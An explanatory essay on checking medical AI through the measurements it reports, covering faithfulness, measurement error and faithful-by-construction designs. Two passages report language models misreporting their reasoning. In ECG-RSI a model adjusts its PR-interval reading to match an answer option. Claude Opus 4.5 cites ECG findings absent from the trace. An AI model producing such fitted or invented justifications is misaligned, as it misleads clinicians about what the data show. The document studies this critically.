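# Checking medical AI through the measurements it reports: verifiability and faithfulness

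## What a measurement-based prediction is and what can be checked in it

An end-to-end medical AI model takes a raw electrocardiogram, X-ray or ultrasound recording and outputs only a diagnosis. A grounded model also outputs intermediate measurements, which are quantities or features that a clinician could measure independently on the same recording, such as the length of an interval, the ratio of two widths, the shape of a wave or the position of a landmark. Many developers and clinicians hold that these measurements make a diagnosis easier to verify, but how much they help depends on what one wants to verify.

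### One case on the paper grid

An electrocardiogram (ECG) model might return "first-degree AV block, PR interval 220 ms". An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of deflections. The first is the P wave, a small bump that appears as the atria (the two upper chambers) activate. The tall, narrow QRS complex follows as activation spreads through the ventricles (the two lower chambers). The T wave appears last, as the ventricles recover electrically.

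The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, so it includes the delay at the atrioventricular (AV) node, the relay between the upper and lower chambers. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens as the heart speeds up, and a long QT interval signals a risk of dangerous ventricular rhythms. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, gives a normal PR interval of 120 to 200 ms and a normal QT interval below roughly 400 to 440 ms, with some disagreement about the QT limit. Kusumoto, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2018), in *2018 Guideline on the Evaluation and Management of Patients With Bradycardia*, define first-degree AV block as a PR interval above 200 ms in a trace where every P wave leads to a QRS complex. They add that "delay" would be more accurate than "block", since every beat still gets through.

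A clinician can check the interval the model reports against the grid on ECG paper. At the standard paper speed of 25 mm per second, a small square is 1 mm wide and lasts 40 ms, and a large square lasts 200 ms. The diagnostic threshold is therefore one large square, and an interval of 220 ms covers five and a half small ones. The clinician counts from the start of the P wave to the first deflection of the QRS complex, repeats this over several beats, and checks whether any P wave has no QRS complex after it. The clinician also checks the paper speed. At 50 mm per second, as Empendium's *Standard Electrocardiography* explains, each small square lasts only 20 ms, so the same interval covers eleven small squares, and a reader who assumed the standard speed would get 440 ms.

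A reader can make this check, but it requires precise measurement. The interval exceeds the threshold by 20 ms, which is half a millimetre on the paper, and a shallow P wave seldom starts sharply enough to locate its onset within that distance. A reported interval of 280 ms would be much easier to confirm.

A clinician given only the label could still measure the PR interval, because the interval defines the diagnosis. But the clinician would then be making the diagnosis afresh, and a disagreement with the software would reveal little about its cause. Suppose the clinician measures 180 ms. If the software reported 220 ms, the clinician can look for the source of a discrepancy of one small square, perhaps a P wave whose start the software placed too early. If the software reported only the label, it may have misplaced a wave, applied a different threshold, or never measured the interval at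 all, and the clinician can't tell which from the ECG tracing.

Imaging has similar measurements. The cardiothoracic ratio is the width of the heart on a frontal chest X-ray divided by the width of the chest, and a value above about one half conventionally suggests an enlarged heart. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart expels with each beat, which clinicians usually estimate from ultrasound. Treatment can depend on such measurements. For patients with AV block who need a permanent pacemaker and will rely on it much of the time, Kusumoto and colleagues prefer pacing methods that imitate the heart's natural activation if the ejection fraction is between 36% and 50%.

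### The argument for grounding

Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, make the case for such models in a review of sixteen publications on dental X-rays. Some of the models they cover classify the image directly. Others trace the outline of the bone, or locate landmarks such as the line where a tooth's enamel meets its root, and compute the distance from there to the bone. The reviewers see an inherent advantage in tracing and landmarks. The outline, the landmark and the distance are what a dentist would measure anyway, so the dentist can inspect them and correct them by hand. Written out in full, the argument runs:

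1. The model reports a measurement that a clinician can repeat on the same recording.
2. By repeating it, the clinician can find out whether the reported value is right.
3. A medically sound criterion leads from that value to the diagnosis.
4. The model reached its diagnosis from that value, by that criterion.
5. No other fact about the patient would change the diagnosis.

Therefore a clinician who confirms the value has verified the diagnosis.

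Printing a measurement next to a diagnosis establishes the first premise and, if the recording is good, the second, but not the other three. The conclusion is also about what a clinician could do, which may differ from what clinicians do in practice. Hashim and colleagues found no study in their set that examined whether seeing a model's output made the reader more accurate.

Checkable evidence does not make a prediction better. *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates this on glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Its software turns measurements from the scans into individually addressable records and checks each machine-readable claim against that patient's records. Predictions of MGMT, a tumour marker, generalised only weakly from one group of patients to another, but the checks worked equally well on correct and incorrect predictions. A passed check means that the cited evidence exists and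 has the stated value; it is not a sign that the prediction is right. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly treats the ability to trace a decision to its data and stable task performance as separate components of trust.

### Four questions inside one check

A reader can check whether the measurement is accurate by counting squares on the ECG's paper grid. Suppose that the true PR interval is 180 ms, but the software misplaces the mark where a wave begins or ends (a delineation error) and reports 220 ms. It then applies the right threshold to the wrong number and prints "first-degree AV block". Small errors matter most close to a threshold. In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) had physicians review cases where checking software had rejected cardiologists' descriptions of a trace. Some of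 the disputes were over a QRS duration of 121 ms against a limit of 120 ms.

A prediction can rest on an accurate measurement and still be wrong because the criterion is medically unsound. If a screening program flags every PR interval above 200 ms as heart disease, it will flag a healthy person whose interval is 220 ms. That conclusion is wrong even though the program measured the interval correctly, based its conclusion on the measurement, and missed nothing in the person's history or the rest of the trace. The interval does meet the definition of first-degree AV block, but the program is wrong to infer heart disease from that label. LITFL's *First Degree Heart Block*, an entry in an online ECG library, lists normal variation among the causes and describes the condition as benign when it occurs alone. The inference is not always wrong, however. The StatPearls entry on the condition advises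 only observation for the vast majority of patients but reports a raised risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and of more severe block. Determining what a long interval implies requires studies that follow many patients, because one patient's trace cannot show it.

Xu and colleagues evaluate the measurement and the conclusion drawn from it separately. Their example is the sentence "The RR intervals are irregularly irregular, which implies Atrial Fibrillation", where an RR interval is the time from one heartbeat to the next. A language model writes and runs code on the signal to check whether the intervals are irregular, and a search through cardiology references checks whether irregular intervals point to atrial fibrillation. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other, and it can pass both even if it played no part in the decision.

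That possibility raises the question of faithfulness, which is whether the decision came from the stated measurement. In the earlier example, the patient's PR interval really is 220 ms, the threshold is sound and nothing else is relevant. Suppose one part of the software measures and prints the interval, but the label comes from a separate network, trained end to end, which has learned to respond to slow heart rates because they often accompanied the condition in its training data. Both outputs are correct, and the clinician's count confirms the 220, but the count doesn't test how the network made its decision. An intervention that overwrites 220 with 160 and holds everything else fixed would test this. If the label stays the same, the decision did not come from the printed number. For first-degree block the harm is limited, since a clinician can ignore the label and apply the 200 ms rule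 to the printed number. Clinicians can't do this for a diagnosis that depends more on judgement.

*ECG-RSI* (2026) includes a language model's working on a multiple-choice question, in which the answer options appear to have influenced the measurement. The correct option gave a PR interval of 298 ms with first-degree AV block. The model estimated 65 pixels between the P wave and the QRS complex and converted this to 337 ms. It then noted that an option gave 298, tried another scale, got 524 ms and dismissed that as unlikely. Finally it chose a different bump as the P wave, which gave 60 pixels and "about 300 ms". Any of the three values would have supported the same diagnosis, so the answer was still correct. But a clinician shown only the final 300 ms would assume it was a reading of the ECG, when the answer options had also influenced it.

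The remaining question is whether the listed measurements are complete, since they can all be correct and still leave out something that mattered. Suppose a standard ten-second ECG strip shows a QRS complex after every P wave and a steady PR interval of 220 ms, so a fixed rule correctly returns first-degree block. An overnight monitor on the same patient then shows an occasional P wave with no QRS complex after it, while the PR interval stays constant around the gap. That pattern is Mobitz type II second-degree block, for which Kusumoto and colleagues recommend a permanent pacemaker regardless of symptoms unless the cause is reversible.

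Dentistry has an ongoing example of this problem. The stage of periodontitis, the gum disease behind the bone loss, depends on probing depth, the attachment of gum to tooth, teeth already lost and several other findings that X-rays don't show. Hashim and colleagues therefore object to calling a model's output a "stage", even if the model measures bone well. The clinician has examined the patient and so has information the software lacks. If the model uses an input it doesn't list, such as the patient's age, that raises a question of faithfulness instead, because the decision came only partly from the stated measurements.

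### Faithfulness, plausibility and heat maps

The standard terms come from research on language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. For a grounded medical model, faithfulness means, more narrowly, the degree to which the model derived its decision from the stated measurements. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a component trained on human explanations to write its own after the fact will tend to produce plausible text, but nothing in its construction makes that text faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and they imagine a judge relying on one to assess the risk that a defendant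 will reoffend.

Jacovi and Goldberg give two warnings that matter for medicine. People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because they would need to know already how the model reached its answer, and then they would not need the explanation. A panel of cardiologists scoring a model's reports is therefore measuring plausibility. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either, because a false explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is correct, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

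Xu and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from late 2025, correctly diagnosed a heart attack from an ECG but cited deep QS complexes and deep Q waves that were not in the trace. Both are recognised signs of a heart attack. They infer that the model chose the diagnosis first and then invented the supporting findings, and they point out that its text names the diagnosis before the findings. This order is weak evidence, since a model could also misread the trace and base its diagnosis on the misreading. In either case, the model's explanation would convince a cardiologist who did not check the ECG.

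Scoring schemes can reward the wrong property. One scale in *ECG-R1* (2026), a study of a language model for ECGs, has "grounded" in its name and gives full marks to a report that cites all the relevant ECG features and links them to diagnoses. As worded, it doesn't require the cited values to match the signal. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) includes a more demanding test, which compares the reports of its system, LuminaECG, with measured heart rate, PR interval and QRS duration. A good result on this test shows that the reports are accurate, but doesn't establish whether they are faithful.

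Heat maps, the older way of explaining an image model, colour each region of the input by its supposed influence on the output. If a heat map of the ECG from the opening case highlighted the area between the P wave and the QRS complex, it would leave all four questions open. It would give no interval to compare with the grid and no threshold to compare with a guideline. The same highlighting could come from a network that responds to a long PR interval, the shape of the P wave or noise in the baseline, so it would not connect the decision to any measurement. It also could not mark a finding that lies outside the trace.

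The map may be correct about location, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe how to test that by erasing the highlighted parts and seeing whether the output changes. But location alone is too little, even when it is guaranteed. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) give about the strongest guarantee possible. Their model judges whether a lung nodule is malignant by dividing a CT slice into 64 patches and excluding some of them. With the pattern of excluded patches held fixed, replacing their contents with noise did not change the output at all in any of the 15 trained copies, so the map of the remaining patches is guaranteed to show where the evidence can lie.

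Parveen and Zia then retrained the model on shuffled labels, which reduced its diagnoses to chance. The new heat maps had a similarity of 0.993 to the originals, about the same as the 0.992 between maps from two properly trained copies of the model. Training had also used radiologists' outlines of the nodules, which were left unshuffled, so the maps still located the nodule whether or not the model could diagnose cancer. A clinician looking at one of these maps could not have told which model produced it. Heat maps made by other methods may not behave this way.

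### Three ways to attach a measurement to a decision

Grounded models can look identical on the screen and differ in how the number relates to the diagnosis.

In the simplest design, a fixed rule computes the decision from the measurements. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses such a system to produce reference answers for testing other models. A neural network marks the P wave, QRS complex and T wave in each of the ECG's twelve leads, and ordinary code turns the marks into intervals and wave heights. If the PR interval is above 200 ms in most of the detected beats, the system records the finding "prolonged PR interval". It then combines the findings into one of 17 diagnoses, using logic diagrams that three board-certified internists validated. Because the diagnosis is computed only from the measurements, they are a faithful explanation of it, and a reader can work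 out by hand how changing an interval would affect the result. Accuracy still depends on the network's marks and on the guidelines behind the criteria, and the system cannot report a condition that has no diagram.

A concept bottleneck model replaces the written rule with a learned one. For example, Parveen and Zia's nodule model estimates six features that radiologists rate when they read a scan, including how spiky the nodule's edge is and how round its shape is, and computes the probability of malignancy from those six estimates alone. A radiologist who disagrees about the edge can overwrite that estimate and see the probability change. The model learns the weight of each feature from training data, so there is no guideline threshold to look up, and the soundness of the rule depends on the data. Leakage also weakens the guarantee of faithfulness, because an estimate of "spikiness" can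 carry information about malignancy beyond what the word means. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any claim that a model is interpretable by design as unproven until it has been tested.

The connection between signal, measurement and diagnosis is loosest when a language model writes the measurements into a report. The model may write "PR interval 220 ms, consistent with first-degree AV block", but nothing in its design forces the diagnosis to depend on the number, or the number on the signal. The explanations used for training are often written to fit a diagnosis that is already known. For *MEETI* (2025), a collection of ECGs with written interpretations, software extracted the measurements beat by beat, and GPT-4o then wrote each interpretation from those values with the known report in its prompt. The values in such text may well be accurate, but a model can learn from it how to justify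 a diagnosis that someone else has made. Oh and colleagues argue that models trained on synthetic explanations of this kind learn to recite the textbook description whatever the trace shows.

*Evidence-Bound Reasoning* proposes a partial remedy. A language model would state its claims in a structured form alongside the prose, and a fixed program would compare each claim with the patient's measurements. This would catch an invented PR interval but would not show whether the model had relied on the real one.

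## How the measurements are obtained and how far they can be trusted

A program that checks a report's claims against the patient's measurements needs reliable measurements. For an ECG, their reliability depends mostly on how well software marks the waves. Oh and colleagues describe their pipeline in enough detail to follow it from the voltage trace to the phrase "prolonged PR interval".

### From the trace to a named finding

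The pipeline first uses a segmentation network to label every instant of the recording. The network processes each of the twelve leads separately and outputs the probabilities that each instant belongs to a P wave, a QRS complex, a T wave or the flat baseline between them. An unbroken run of "P wave" labels marks the start and end of one P wave.

The network often misses P waves that have no QRS complex after them. These waves matter because they distinguish first-degree block from the more severe kinds. A second program therefore searches the gaps between heartbeats where the network found no P wave. It builds a template from the average length and height of the P waves already found in the same lead. It accepts a new bump only if the bump lasts at least 60 ms, is taller than 5% of the neighbouring QRS complex's height and deflects in the same direction as the template.

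A heartbeat has only one T wave, so where the network marked several, the software then keeps the one whose timing best fits the QT interval. It also discards any wave that fewer than 4 of the 12 leads show at the same moment, which removes noise confined to one or two electrodes. The software measures each accepted wave from the earliest start to the latest end among the leads that show it. A clinician who measures in a single lead may therefore get a slightly different PR interval, even if neither measurement is wrong.

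The program then calculates the PR interval and the other durations from the marks, along with the height of each wave above the baseline, the shape of the QRS complex and the displacement of the ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave). It applies fixed criteria, such as the 200 ms limit, to turn these values into named findings, and no later step corrects a misplaced mark.

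### Whether the software finds the waves

Oh and colleagues tested the software's marks on the Lobachevsky University database (LUDB), a public set of 200 ten-second ECGs on which cardiologists had marked the waves. They trained on 80% of the recordings and tested on 10%, and repeated this with three random splits. In the results below, recall is the share of the cardiologists' marks that the software found, and precision is the share of the software's marks that matched a cardiologist's mark.

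| Wave | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| QRS complex | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| T wave | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| P wave | 0.978 | 0.937 |

P waves are the hardest, partly because they are so small that modest noise can hide or imitate them. They can also occur without the QRS complex that normally follows and helps locate them. The reference marks are also incomplete, because the cardiologists who annotated LUDB left P waves unmarked when no QRS complex followed or when the atria and ventricles were beating independently. A network trained on these marks learns to skip such waves, and a program that finds them gets a lower score.

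The search for missing P waves, together with the other corrections, raised recall for P-wave starts from 0.972 to 0.978 and lowered precision from 0.942 to 0.934. Oh and colleagues attribute the drop in precision to real P waves that the database leaves unmarked. They show an example trace but give no count, and the drop is much smaller than the uncertainty on the precision figure (±0.036). Older tools were far less precise. About a quarter of the P-wave starts marked by NeuroKit2, a widely used open-source package, matched nothing the cardiologists had marked.

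These scores are weak evidence that the intervals are accurate, though, because the test counts a mark as correct if it lies within 150 ms of the cardiologist's. Software that placed the start of a P wave 100 ms too early would pass, but it would report a PR interval of 260 ms in a patient whose interval is 160 ms. The table shows that the pipeline finds nearly all the waves, but judging how well it measures them requires the timing error in milliseconds.

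### How large the errors are

*Automated Fetal Magnetocardiography Reconstruction Using a Biophysical Forward Model* (2026) gives such errors for a different network, tested on 295 two-second stretches of ECG. The standard deviation (SD) of the error was 2.7 ms for the start of the P wave and 3.0 ms for the start of the QRS complex. Both marks were about 2 ms early on average, so this bias nearly cancels in the PR interval. The recommended SD limits, based on the spread among expert cardiologists, are much looser, at 10.2 ms and 6.5 ms. If the two errors are independent, the SD of the PR interval error is the square root of the sum of their squared SDs, which is about 4 ms for this network and about 12 ms for software that only just meets the limits.

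The QT interval is harder to measure because the T wave fades gradually into the baseline. *QT Interval Dispersion 36 Years On* (Rodríguez González, Ballesteros Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to locate the end of the T wave. A reader can take the point where the falling wave meets the baseline, extend a tangent from its steepest part down to the baseline or, if another small wave overlaps it, use the trough between the two. The three methods give different answers on the same beat. The review reports a variation between readers of 30.6 ms for the end of the T wave and 6.5 ms for the start of the QRS complex, with about the same spread among nineteen automated systems. The fetal magnetocardiography paper lists the same two figures as twice the standard deviation, so the standard deviation for the end of the T wave is probably about 15 ms.

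Two readers can also differ consistently in their measurements. In *Feasibility of 12-lead ECG reconstruction at rest and during adenosine stress perfusion*, the readers' QT measurements differed by 11.5 ms on average, with 95% of the differences between −39.4 and 15.6 ms. Those ECGs came from a study inside an MRI scanner, which is not routine practice.

*QTcNet* (Plagwitz, Doldi and colleagues, 2025) compared software with a cardiologist in measuring QTc, the QT interval corrected for heart rate, on 210 ordinary hospital ECGs. A widely used commercial system was off by 23.4 ms on average, and by more than 50 ms in 7.1% of recordings. The paper's own neural network was off by 13.9 ms on average, and by more than 50 ms in 3.8%. The commercial readings also averaged about 13 ms longer than the cardiologist's, but some of that difference may come from how the QT interval was defined. The cardiologist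 mainly used the tangent method, and an earlier comparison cited in the paper found automated readings too long against that method but not against the baseline method.

Measurements can be accurate on average but far off in individual recordings. Vrdoljak and Racz (2026), in *Multi-Tier Validation of a Single-Lead Wearable ECG Signal-Processing Pipeline*, tested a wrist-worn device on 31 healthy volunteers and found almost no average bias in the QT interval. But the errors varied so much between recordings that Vrdoljak and Racz advise against interpreting an individual patient's QT from a single trace. Racz works for the manufacturer, which makes the unfavourable finding easier to believe.

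### What an error of 10 ms does at a threshold

Suppose the error in a PR interval is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and an SD of 10 ms. This lies between the 4 ms and 12 ms worked out above. The probability that a patient with true interval μ gets a reading above 200 ms is

P(reading > 200) = Φ((μ − 200) / 10),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A true interval of 195 ms is half a standard deviation below the limit, and the software will call it prolonged about 31% of the time. At 180 ms the figure is about 2%. The same error works in the other direction, so the software will also call a true interval of 205 ms normal about 31% of the time.

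A reviewer may see only "PR 203 ms". If every true value had been equally likely beforehand, the chance that the true interval exceeds 200 ms would be 62%. But most people's intervals are well below 200 ms. If, for illustration, true values in the screened population average 160 ms with an SD of 25 ms, the chance falls to about 38%, so a patient with a reading of 203 ms probably has a normal PR interval. The chance would be higher in a clinic where conduction disease is common. The reviewer can't tell from the reading alone how large the measurement error is or which population the patient came from.

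Measuring again is of limited help because the reviewer also makes errors. If the software's error and the reviewer's error each have an SD of 10 ms, their readings of the same trace will differ with an SD of about 14 ms, so a reviewer who gets 197 ms has not shown that the software was wrong. It is more sensible to conclude that the interval is borderline, but a rule with a single cut-off has no borderline category.

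Using more beats helps if the errors are independent from beat to beat. Under the rule that most beats must exceed 200 ms, a patient with a true interval of 195 ms and eleven recorded beats gets the label about 9% of the time, down from 31% for a single beat. An error that repeats in every beat, such as placing the start of a shallow P wave too early, doesn't average out. Oh and colleagues left borderline recordings, such as those with a PR interval of 205 ms, out of the benchmark they built on their pipeline.

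### Measurements on images

Like the dental models, imaging software computes a distance, ratio or angle from an outline or a set of landmarks. Either can be used to measure the Cobb angle, which shows how far a spine curves sideways. It is the angle between the most tilted vertebrae on a frontal X-ray, and 10° or more counts as scoliosis. The method in *Interpretable automated cobb angle measurement in adolescent idiopathic scoliosis* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) detects landmarks and computes the angle from them. The method in *Deep learning automates Cobb angle measurement compared with multi-expert observers* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) outlines the whole spine, fits a smooth curve through its middle, finds where the curve tilts most and draws the resulting angle on the film.

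Li and colleagues had seven specialists measure the same 81 films. Any two specialists differed by 5.17° on average, and the software differed from them by 4.17°. One specialist differed from the others by 7.49° on average, which accounts for part of the disagreement among the specialists. Part of the software's 4.17° difference comes from the specialists' own errors. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, even a perfect measurement would differ from the specialists' by about 3.7°. But this comparison would not reveal a bias that the software shares with all seven specialists.

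To measure ejection fraction, software typically outlines the left ventricle at its fullest and emptiest, estimates the two volumes and divides their difference by the larger one. In *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice*, two observers differed by 1.13 percentage points on average, and a change had to exceed 6.4 points to be distinguishable from measurement error. Reported errors for automated measurements vary a lot between studies. *Dual-flow convolutional neural network for automatic measurement of left ventricular ejection fraction* reports average errors between 3.05 and 5.84 points at four outside centres. A review, *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, describes a system by Hu and colleagues that analysed more than 14,000 imaging studies. Its measurements were 1.8 points too low on average, but the limits of agreement,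 the range that should hold about 95% of the differences from manual values, were ±14.9 points.

For a patient whose manual value is 45%, those limits allow an automated reading anywhere from about 28% to 58%. That spread extends past both ends of the 36% to 50% range in which the guideline of Kusumoto and colleagues favors a more natural form of pacing. Agreement was closer on good images, so a developer's accuracy figure is of limited use to a clinic whose images are worse than the developer's. Human readings also vary, so they are not a fixed standard. *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, another review, cites a validation on 602 studies in which software disagreed less with any one of three readers than the readers did among themselves.

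More basically, radiologists have not settled how to measure the cardiothoracic ratio. Belde, Kettner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and comparison of measurement methods for determining the cardiothoracic ratio*, found eight definitions in 38 studies. Some draw a single line across the heart, while others add the distances from the midline to its left and right borders. Some measure the chest at its widest point, others level with one dome of the diaphragm. Belde and colleagues applied five of the definitions to films of ten patients. For one patient the ratio ranged from 0.49 to 0.54, and for three of the ten, whether the ratio reached the usual cut-off of 0.5 depended on the definition. Ten patients are too few to show how often this happens, but software can evidently trace the heart and chest perfectly and still give a ratio on the other side of the cut-off from that of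 a radiologist who uses another definition.

### When a correct number means nothing

Every measurement also makes sense only under certain conditions. The PR interval is measured from the start of the P wave, which is absent in atrial fibrillation because the atria quiver instead of contracting together. Any PR interval printed for such a trace is an artefact of the software.

The QTc fails less obviously. The usual correction, Bazett's formula, divides the QT interval by the square root of the RR interval in seconds:

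QTc = QT / √RR.

Correcting the QT interval for heart rate assumes a steady rhythm, in which one RR interval can represent the heart rate. In atrial fibrillation, the RR interval changes from beat to beat. A QT of 360 ms gives a QTc of 465 ms if the RR interval is 0.6 seconds, and 360 ms if it is 1 second. The first value looks prolonged and the second looks normal, although both are calculated correctly.

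A value from one pair of beats means very little, and averaging over many beats gives a steadier figure. Plagwitz and colleagues found larger errors in patients with atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, both for their network and the commercial system. Some of that extra error may come from the reference values, because their cardiologist computed each one from two consecutive R peaks (the tall spikes of the QRS complex).

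On X-rays, the ratio depends on how the technician takes the picture. The 0.5 cut-off applies to a film taken from back to front, with the patient's chest against the detector. For a patient who can't leave bed, the technician usually puts the detector behind the back and takes the film from front to back. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. A normal heart can then exceed the cut-off even if the software measures the shadow correctly. Belde and colleagues note that breathing out also raises the ratio, and that turning the patient can make the heart look larger or smaller.

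A clinician who remeasures the same film will get the same misleading ratio, so remeasuring can't catch this kind of error. Someone has to check the rhythm or the projection first. Software can do part of this. *X-Ragent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withholds its measurements when a chest film fails a validity check.

### Overlays and bare numbers

When software reports only "PR 203 ms", a clinician has to repeat the whole count on the paper grid to check it. If the software also draws its marks on the trace, the clinician only has to judge whether they are in the right place, and a mark on the wrong bump is obvious at a glance. In *ECG-RSI*, a language model changed which bump it took for the P wave until its interval matched an answer option, which would have been easy to catch with marks on the trace. Drawn measurements could save more time on a spine X-ray.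 Li and colleagues' specialists needed between 40 seconds and a few minutes to measure each film, whereas checking lines already drawn on it takes only a look. The study did not time the checking, so the amount of time saved is a guess.

An overlay also shows which definition of a measurement the software used. If the software draws lines across the heart and chest, a radiologist can see where it measured each width, which a ratio of 0.52 alone would not show.

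An overlay reveals large errors better than small ones. At the standard paper speed, 50 ms is 1.25 mm, and a mark that far out of place is usually visible if the wave has a clear edge. An error of 10 ms is a quarter of a millimetre, about the thickness of the printed line, so an overlay is little help to the reviewer with a reading of 203 ms. On a bedside film, a neatly drawn outline does not correct for the projection. The check also works only if the software computed the number from the marks shown on the screen.

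Plagwitz and colleagues' network computes the QTc straight from the signal without locating the start of the QRS complex or the end of the T wave. Heat maps suggest that it responds mostly to those regions and to the R peak, but they give no endpoints to check. When the signal is unclear, the network tends to output a value near the average of about 450 ms, which looks like any other reading. It was more accurate than the commercial system on the same recordings, but a clinician who doubts one of its values still has to measure the interval by hand.

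## Systems that compute the decision from the measurements

Some systems, like the rule-based ECG pipeline of Oh and colleagues, compute the decision from the measurements alone. The cardiothoracic ratio is a simpler case, since it takes only one division.

### A ratio that a reader can recompute

Suppose software outlines the heart and lungs on a chest X-ray and finds that the heart is 250 pixels wide and the lungs 500, a ratio of 0.50. *CXReasonAgent* (Lee, Yoon and Choi, 2026) classifies a heart as enlarged if the ratio is at least 0.50 on a film taken from back to front, or at least 0.55 on one taken from front to back. The heart in this example is therefore classified as enlarged if the film was taken from back to front, and as normal otherwise.

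The whole decision is a function of three inputs:

decision = g(heart width, lung width, projection).

Two films with the same heart width, chest width and projection must get the same answer, whatever else they show. A radiologist who thinks the outline includes 10 pixels of fat beside the heart can recalculate the ratio without running the software again. It becomes 240 / 500, or 0.48, which is normal on either projection. The pixels cancel, so there is no need to convert them to centimetres. The screen must also show the projection, because a ratio of 0.52 is normal on one projection and abnormal on the other.

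This property is called faithfulness by construction, and the idea comes from natural language processing. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) splits a text classifier into two models. The first extracts a short passage from a document, and the second, trained only on such passages, assigns the label. The passage is a faithful explanation because the second model receives no other text.

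The guarantee that the classifier received only the extracted passage holds even if the classifier is a neural network too complicated for anyone to follow. The guarantee doesn't cover how the classifier used the passage or why the extractor selected it. With the cardiothoracic ratio, a reader can also repeat the calculation. If a neural network replaces the division, the guarantee about inputs still holds, but a reader can no longer recompute the result by hand.

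Both versions discard information. Software that decides from two widths and a projection can't report a pneumonia on the same film. *Why do you think that?* (2020) describes a similar design for text and acknowledges that the design achieves faithfulness by leaving out everything except the selected sentences.

### A tissue map between the scan and the decision

The best-known medical system of this kind uses a scan of the retina to recommend how urgently a specialist should see the patient. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues built it at the AI company DeepMind with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, and described it in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018). The system uses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional pictures made from reflected near-infrared light.

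A segmentation network first produces a tissue map by assigning each point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include healthy layers, signs of disease such as fluid, and image artefacts. A second network receives only this map and recommends urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. It also estimates the probability of each of several retinal diseases.

To train the segmentation network, people marked the tissues by hand on 877 scans, but on only about three of the 128 slices in each. The trained network then produced maps for 14,884 further scans with known diagnoses and referral decisions, and the second network learned from those maps. On 997 new patients, the system made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight human experts working from the same scans. The system never sent an urgent patient to observation only.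 An end-to-end network that De Fauw and colleagues trained for comparison also had an error rate of 5.5%, so passing everything through the map did not measurably reduce accuracy.

De Fauw and colleagues then tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, on which the same tissues look different. The system made the wrong referral decision for 46.6% of 116 patients. The segmentation network had labeled the unfamiliar textures as additional retinal layers, so the second network received an incorrect tissue map.

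To repair it, they marked tissues by hand on 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the segmentation network on the old and new scans together. They did not change the second network or give it new referral decisions to learn from. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. The sample is too small to show that the system did better on the new machine than on the old one, but its performance had clearly recovered. The gain was smaller on a third type of scanner, where retraining with six marked scans lowered the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8% of 61 scans, a difference of four patients.

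The failure was also easy to see, because De Fauw and colleagues had trained five copies of the segmentation network, and the copies produced very different maps of the unfamiliar scans. A clinician who saw the maps would have had good reason to distrust the referral, and a developer would have known to retrain the segmentation network. An end-to-end network has no intermediate output that could reveal the fault in this way.

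Still, the map doesn't let a clinician recompute the referral. The viewer displays the volume of each tissue next to the recommendation, but the second network uses the full three-dimensional map, so the shape or position of a pocket of fluid may matter as much as its volume. No written rule specifies how much fluid makes a case urgent. A clinician who agrees with every label on the map but disagrees with "urgent" is in much the same position as the user of an end-to-end model, except that the cause must lie in the map or in how the second network processed it.

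The map also allows only one label per point, and De Fauw and colleagues warn that this may not capture all the information that other diagnoses require. They suggest adding channels for continuous features such as inflammation. That would probably improve accuracy, but each added channel would give clinicians more to inspect.

### What followed in eye care

Later retinal systems have often relaxed the rule that the decision must come from the map alone. Yim, Chopra and colleagues (2020), a group that included several of the same researchers, describe one such system in *Predicting conversion to wet age-related macular degeneration using deep learning*. It predicts whether a patient with the wet form of macular degeneration in one eye will develop it in the other, and it combines a model that works from the tissue map with one that works from the raw scan. A clinician can still look at the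 map, but the prediction may depend partly on a feature that the map doesn't contain.

*SAIL* (2026) keeps even less of the original separation. Its developers first train a network to outline the retinal layers, then add a classification stage and train the network to name diseases. Learning the anatomy first gives the classifier a good starting point, but nothing restricts it to the outlines. The term "anatomy-aligned" can describe both this kind of network and one that decides from a map, but only the latter is faithful by construction.

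*Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (2025) describes a system closer to the 2018 one by De Fauw and colleagues. It converts the segmented blood vessels of the retina into a graph, a set of linked elements, and a second network uses the graph to stage diabetic eye disease. Like the 2018 system, it still needs an ordinary neural network for the segmentation.

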